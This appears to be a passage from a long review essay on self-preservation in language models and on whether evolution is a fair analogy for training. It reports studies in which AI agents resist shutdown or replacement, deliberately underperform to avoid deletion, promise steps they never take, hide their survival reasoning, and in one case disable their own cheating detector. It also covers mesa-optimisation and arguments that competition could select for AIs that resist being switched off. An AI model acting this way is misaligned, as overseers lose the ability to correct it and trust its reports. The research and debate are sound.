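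Researchers can deliberately train a language model to favour its own survival. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on answers that argued for its continued operation. It then made similar arguments in new scenarios about shutdown and replacement, most strongly when the training answers explained why its survival mattered. The tendency can also appear as a side effect. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes work by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, which the training text never mentioned.

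Neither experiment shows that ordinary training has this effect. Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs of it in Claude 4's training, but alignment improved during reinforcement learning. They mostly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted largely of conversations without tools. Their conclusion covers only one developer's models.

Another approach is to keep a decision the same and change the model's role in it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) gave 23 models the test scores of a deployed AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged 1,000 cases twice, once as the deployed system and once as the replacement. Most models reversed their decision in over 40% of cases, favouring themselves each time. As the deployed system, they often cited the costs of switching, but they dismissed those costs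 when they were the replacement.

This could still be role-play, since a model may argue for whichever side the prompt assigns it. Migliarini and colleagues therefore added a neutral judge. Models mostly agreed with the judge when assigned the role of the replacement, but the most biased models often disagreed with it when assigned the role of the deployed system. The bias thus came mainly from resisting replacement, although a model playing a threatened employee might also resist.

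Wording had large effects here too. One version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself in 77% of cases. The rate fell to 68% when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and to 32% when the prompt instructed the model to accept replacement. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision in only 3.5% of cases, but in a test with real products it often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores.

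### How newer models react to shutdown

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from late 2026, in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself. The agent might have to report its own fault, give up access or hand its work to a replacement. Agents resisted or delayed the outcome the person needed in 26% of runs, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some resistance was mild, such as arguing before complying, but in most of the runs where agents resisted or delayed, the needed outcome never happened. Agents often promised a step but never took it, which someone reading only the conversation could miss.

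Some of the scenarios came in pairs that differed only in who would bear the cost, which helps to separate the explanations:

- When a high test score would lead to an agent's deletion, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of runs, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences.
- When asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory, a coding agent resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

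Reducing the threat from permanent deletion to restricted operation cut the share of runs in which agents cited their own fate from 10% to 3%. The share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Concern for the task can't explain the drop, and concern for the agent itself can't explain why task citations held steady. These results show that an agent's own fate can affect its behaviour, but they don't show why. A model imitating a character that fears deletion would respond to the threat the same way as one whose training had produced a preference for survival.

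Telling agents that they were being tested reduced resistance only from 68% to 60%, so awareness of the test probably explains little of the resistance. Agents' stated reasons are a poor guide to their private reasoning. In 35 of the 79 runs where gpt-oss-120b resisted, its private reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it gave the person that reason in only 17 of them.

Training a model to pass one test may not help it on another. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behaviour. In SurvAIval, Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of runs, but mostly by delaying, often handing the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reasonable.

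Resistance was much rarer when researchers interrupted ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of programming tasks and gave agents a way to check who had sent them. Seven models obeyed the great majority of requests. When they didn't, they often said that the task came first, that it was nearly finished or that the request looked suspicious.

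An agent that always stops when told to is easy for an outsider to disable, so some apparent resistance may be a sensible precaution. When models had no way to check who sent a request to stop, most disobeyed more often, but some also obeyed fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests hidden in files it was reading.

Models have also acted to keep other models running, which a drive for their own survival would not explain. The University of California researchers who found this suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may be copying human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

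### Survival behaviour without selection

Survival behaviour has far fewer plausible explanations in evolved agents than in language-model agents. The evolved Khepera robots recharged because robots that reached the charger kept scoring for longer and left more copies. Researchers can check this by repeating the evolution with robots that keep running on an empty battery. If recharging no longer evolves, its effect on the score was the cause. The robots' selection history also explains their mistakes, such as following the lamp to a corner with no charger.

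Agents in the Sugarscape world reproduce and die too, but all agents controlled by the same model share the same weights. An agent that kills its neighbour and has offspring doesn't pass on a greater tendency to kill, because the offspring runs on the same model. The attack rate therefore reflects the model as its developers released it, however many generations pass. Like the models asked to keep two levels in balance, these agents only read about their needs, and those needs never changed their weights.

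Other artificial-life worlds for language models have the same limitation. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents gather energy, reproduce and die, but the texts they leave behind are the main thing that accumulates across generations. *OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, with a spending budget as their metabolism. The agents developed differently, and the project recorded its first income earned by an agent. However, six agents are far too few to show selection.

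Researchers could give language-model agents a known history of selection in a simulated world. The starting agents would differ in their weights or standing instructions. In one population, agents that gathered more energy would leave more copies, with small changes. In a comparison population, a program would choose at random which agents to copy. If attacks became more common only in the first population, selection would be the likely cause of the increase. Any attacks by the starting agents would still have to come from the text, the prompt or the training. This experiment would not show whether competition between developers selects for self-protective models.

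## How far evolution resembles the training of today's models

Selection explains why the Khepera robots recharged. Language models have no comparable history of selection, but they are trained, and people who worry about AI have long used evolution to predict what training will produce. These predictions are reliable only to the extent that training resembles evolution. Evolved robots complicate the comparison because in some ways they are closer to language models than to animals.

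| Feature | Evolution in nature | Evolution of the Khepera robots | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes that build a learning brain | Weights of the working network | Weights of the working network |
| Feedback behind each update | Which individuals left offspring | One score per robot life | A calculated change for every weight |
| Reward during learning | Inherited | None, because the robots didn't learn | Developers supply it |
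| Human text | None | None | Most of the early training data |
| Death and reproduction | Both | A program copies the best networks | Neither, though developers replace old versions |
| Foresight | None | Designers choose the score and the arena | Developers choose data, rewards and tests |

### Evolution as an example of mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was.

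Training is also an optimiser, because it searches for weights that do well on a stated measure, the base objective. The resulting network may itself run a search, for example by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the standard it uses to compare plans its mesa-objective. Developers write only the base objective. Training produces the mesa-objective by keeping whatever led to good behaviour on the training examples.

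Such a network could make the same kind of mistake as the agent that ran past its coin. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of training mazes in which every door is red, so an agent earns the same reward whether it aims for doors or for red things. They would call the agent pseudo-aligned if it headed for other red objects once the doors were blue.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a natural example of one optimiser producing another with a different objective. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses, but people make plans, which often have nothing to do with spreading genes. Some people even decide not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. A single case can show that something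 is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

Artificial life offers little evidence on whether optimisers arise by themselves. Ackley and Littman's simulated animals contain an optimiser, a learning rule that searches for better weights, but the programmers wrote that rule and evolution supplied only the judgements of good and bad that guide it. Floreano and Mondada found a rough map of the arena in their robot's hidden units, but no sign that the robot compared routes. These experiments are better evidence of how an agent's existing objective can go wrong.

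Newer language models have more room for search than older ones. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against building superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses how the number of successive steps a model can take limits its search. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four successive operations in each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and build on them, which lets them list and compare plans. The objective in such a search often comes from the user's instructions, so finding a search inside a model doesn't by itself show that training gave the model an objective of its own.

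### Squirrels, sweeteners and flattery

In another part of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system on a target doesn't determine what the system will want. A squirrel hoards nuts without any concept of winter or genes. Its ancestors needed food long before they could have planned for winter, and an instinct to hoard was much easier for evolution to find than a brain that could plan. Human taste has a similar history, and *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* recounts the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener that supplies no energy.

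Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient-based training also tends to pick whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Their present-day example is that training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models kept doing so with people at risk of psychosis. If a flattering answer and a helpful one get the same approval, the approval data can't show whether a model is trying to help or trying to be told it has helped.

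The sucralose and flattery examples, however, concern the reward more than what the agent learns from it. The nervous system does reward sweetness, and people did reward flattery. A model that flatters has learned what its training rewarded, like the thirsty agents whose rewards taught them to stand at the water and drink. The red-door example differs because the reward was right and the agent could still learn the wrong goal.

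### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, accepts that people don't pursue genetic fitness but denies that we can infer much about AI from this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that evolution acted on genes rather than directly on human values. Genes set up a way of learning and a set of rewards, and each person's values then formed through experience. He argues that once we know how someone learns, what they find rewarding and where they grew up, their evolutionary history adds no information about their values.

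Training a model changes the working network itself, so Pope prefers to compare it with how a person learns over a lifetime. That comparison is more encouraging because people tend to value things like those they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to get rid of them. In predicting how a system's values relate to its training, Pope roughly estimated that human learning should get about 60% of the weight and human evolution about 4%. A later note shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

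Pope also argues that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so they couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection can only act on differences. For the concept to be inborn, genes would have had to encode a model of DNA, because nothing early humans saw or felt revealed that DNA existed. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty and helpfulness, so this particular obstacle doesn't apply to them.

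Researchers also disagree about how large a role lifetime learning plays in people. Answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give lifetime learning a smaller role. If they are right, genes determine more of what people want than Pope's account suggests. Evolution would then be a better guide to people, though not necessarily to a network with no genome.

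The reply weakens some of the evidence from artificial life. In Kanagawa and Doya's first world, evolution could change only the agents' two reward weights. The agents' restlessness, and the liking for pitfalls in the later predator world, show how inherited rewards evolve. Developers write a model's rewards or train a separate model to supply them, so those rewards need not evolve the same way. Shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad inherited judgement, also needs both levels.

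But the Khepera experiment had only one level of optimization. Evolution set the weights of the network that controlled the robot, as training does for a language model, and the robot still followed the lamp away from its charger. Sims's falling towers also evolved without any learning. Pope's distinction therefore does not undermine either result.

### Why access to the weights is not enough

The best answer to Pope is that training changes a network's weights directly but its goals only indirectly. Training calculates its adjustments from what the network does on the training examples. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs on all of those examples get the same score, even if they would behave differently on other inputs. Which of the two training finds depends on the starting weights and on which kinds of solution the method reaches most easily.

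The agent that ran past its coin shows this without evolution. Gradient-based training shaped its network directly, the reward was correct, and the agent still learned to head for the right-hand end of the level. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia objects that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. That objection fairly describes behaviour on inputs like the training data, where the coin agent also did well.

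In Pope's own comparison, too, goals can differ from what training rewarded. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible if it killed someone they loved. They have come to value the person, and no longer choose whatever would bring the most reward. Pope acknowledges this and doesn't claim that aligning AI is easy, but argues that human values stay recognisably connected to past rewards, whereas the comparison with evolution makes the connection between training and goals look almost arbitrary.

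In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that modern people and their ancestors are more like two separate training runs than one trained system moved to a new environment, because modern people have spent their whole lives learning in the modern world. This seems right for learned values but is less convincing for the taste for sweetness, because the inherited reward has hardly changed while the food has.

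Some people deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that intelligence enormously increased human numbers instead of driving the species extinct, which is success in evolutionary terms. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks readers to imagine an offer to be killed and replaced by something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible, which few people would accept. The population figures show how well human desires have served as a proxy for genetic fitness so far, while the thought experiment concerns what people would do with an option their ancestors never had. Like the population figures, a model's good record in ordinary use is evidence of how well its training has worked so far, rather than of what it would do with new options.

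The size of the gap in practice remains in dispute, and experiments on trained models are a better guide to it than either analogy. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* agrees, ranking tests of language models first, human learning second and evolution last. Recent tests partly support each side. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents were far from arbitrary, yet some of them outlasted the rewards that had produced them. In the alignment pretraining study, documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect in the intended direction, though only on answers to written scenarios.

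### How much one update can correct

The two processes are closer mathematically than they look. Suppose a mutation adds a small random amount ε to each of a network's weights. If g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises with each weight, the score changes by about g·ε, the sum of each weight's slope times its change. If networks leave copies in proportion to their scores, the average change that selection passes on is proportional to

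average of (g·ε) × ε = σ² × g

where σ² is the variance of the mutations. This points in the same direction as a gradient step. It is also why evolution strategies can train language models, since they average random changes in just this way.

The equation describes only the average update, and the update from a finite population also has a random part. With N copies and n weights, the random part is about √(n/N) times as large as the useful part. For Qiu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and its 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as large. Training still worked, presumably because most of the random changes had little effect on the answers. Gradient-based training calculates g instead of sampling it with random changes to the weights, but the result is still an estimate because it uses a limited batch of examples.

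Natural selection supplies very little information by comparison. Keeping the best 20 of 100 animals, as in Nolfi and Floreano's grid-world example, provides at most log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits per generation. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate a handful of bits per generation for human ancestors. The genetic information for building a person also had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about a thousand times as much space.

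Evolution's coarse feedback matters most for traits that have little effect on fitness. Kanagawa and Doya's agents kept a liking for poisonous food in most runs because a stronger appetite for good food kept them alive. A gradient would correct that liking separately whenever it lowered the score, even slightly. Findings about drives that drifted because selection was too weak should therefore transfer poorly to today's models. Those about situations that never came up during training should transfer well, because even an exact gradient is calculated only from the training examples. Reward hacking should transfer too, since a loophole raises the score under either method.

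Yudkowsky and Soares see the larger capacity of neural networks as a reason for concern. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes had little room to specify when to fake friendship, so a simple solution was to make people who really cared about their friends. A network with billions of weights has room for a huge number of separate conversational habits, which could all seem friendly without anything like care behind them.

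The extra room could also help, because a network, unlike a genome, can hold a detailed idea of what its developers want. Some evidence suggests that training changes more than separate habits. Training on Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs helped reduce blackmail even though the stories didn't target it, which shouldn't happen if the model were only a collection of unconnected habits. Some blackmail remained, and the result doesn't show whether the model cares about anyone.

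### Text, death and culture

Evolved agents had to get every drive from their own world, as some of Kanagawa and Doya's prey got their fear of predators. Language models begin by learning to predict text in which people fear death, look after friends and tell lies. Artificial life is therefore a poor guide to which drives a language model will show first. An experiment in which survival behaviour emerged without human examples doesn't explain why a chatbot argues against being replaced.

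However, learning to predict human writing does not necessarily give a model human motives. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, nobody has to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Later training strengthens some of the behaviour a model can imitate and suppresses the rest, but this does not show whether the model has the motives behind that behaviour or is only imitating it.

Death separates the processes in another way. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second performs about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, and argues that AI training has no similar reserve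 waiting to be released, because it already stores what it learns in the weights. To repeat the human pattern, developers would have to:

- build an inner learner whose objective makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it
- let it run without supervision.

This argument is mainly about how suddenly abilities might grow, and Pope accepts that AI progress could still speed up quickly if AI contributes to AI research. Agents that keep notes and read one another's work also reintroduce a little cultural learning, as Vaid's agents did when they copied cheats from a shared record. What they learn this way is stored outside the weights, so developers can read it but training doesn't correct it.

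Findings that depend on reproduction do not carry over to language models, which have no offspring to benefit. Abrantes and colleagues' agents sacrificed themselves because their reward counted surviving relatives, and Hamon and colleagues' agents ate with restraint in a world where their offspring lived off the same patch. The Khepera robot's reason for recharging carries over better, because it applied within a single lifetime.

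### When AI systems compete

Even if training is unlike evolution, selection could still act on the finished models. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* makes this point about any stored code. Evolution is a physical process as well as a type of algorithm, so a better training method doesn't stop it.

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks developed the idea into an argument about AI risk, which Boudry and Friederich set out and then criticise in *The Selfish Machine*. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970: individuals differ, some differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets them, because AI systems differ, companies keep and copy the more successful ones, and new versions resemble old ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism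 evolves only in special circumstances, such as when relatives help each other or favours are returned. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will hold between people and much more capable AIs, so he expects competition to favour AIs that are selfish and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them a bare minimum. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to ask how closely a process resembles standard biological cases of evolution. In those cases, mutations are small and blind, and traits pass from parent to offspring. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, so a system's traits don't all come from a single line of descent. Most importantly, developers can often predict what a change will do.

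They conclude that AI development is closer to domestication. A gene for docility spreads among sheep because farmers breed from docile sheep. The gene is "selfish" only in the technical sense that it gets copied. The sheep remain docile, and fierce competition between farmers doesn't have to change that.

A small calculation shows what each side needs to be true. Suppose versions of an AI agent with some harmful trait gain a fraction s more copies in each round than versions without it, and people reject a fraction d of those copies because of the trait. The trait spreads when

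(1 + s) × (1 − d) > 1

If people reject no copies, a trait with a 5% advantage that starts in 1% of agents reaches half of them in about 94 rounds, or under two years if a round takes a week. If people reject 5% of the copies with the trait in every round, it slowly dies out. Weak supervision can therefore offset a weak advantage, provided that it applies to every generation and people can detect the trait.

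Hendrycks would be right if harmful traits brought an advantage and the rejection rate stayed close to zero. The rate could be that low because people fail to notice a harmful trait, as Ofria did at first with his Avida programs, or because they notice it but keep the agent since their competitors use it. The rate would also be zero if AIs copied themselves without anyone's permission. Boudry and Friederich call this last case "going feral" and agree that it would be dangerous. They expect AIs in truly Darwinian competition to resist being switched off.

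The domestication reply holds only if people can see the trait, object to it and control the copying. Breeders can also want the wrong thing. They gave bulldogs flat faces because people liked the look, and many bulldogs struggle to breathe. Users' approval similarly helped to produce flattery in language models, without any competition among selfish AIs.

The evidence so far fits domestication better, but it is thin. In Gray Swan's tests, the models that cheated least came from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition has evidently not forced every successful company to sell the agents that cheat most, although a single set of tests gives no evidence about traits that testers miss. The coding agent that disabled its own cheating detector shows the risk of letting a program do the selecting. The trick was not visible in the agent's perfect score, and reading an agent's code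 takes more effort than ranking it by score.

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when traits pass freely between lineages. The mEDEA robots may be an exception, because their controllers passed freely from robot to robot and selection still acted on the controllers themselves. Selection could also act on text that language-model agents copy from one another.
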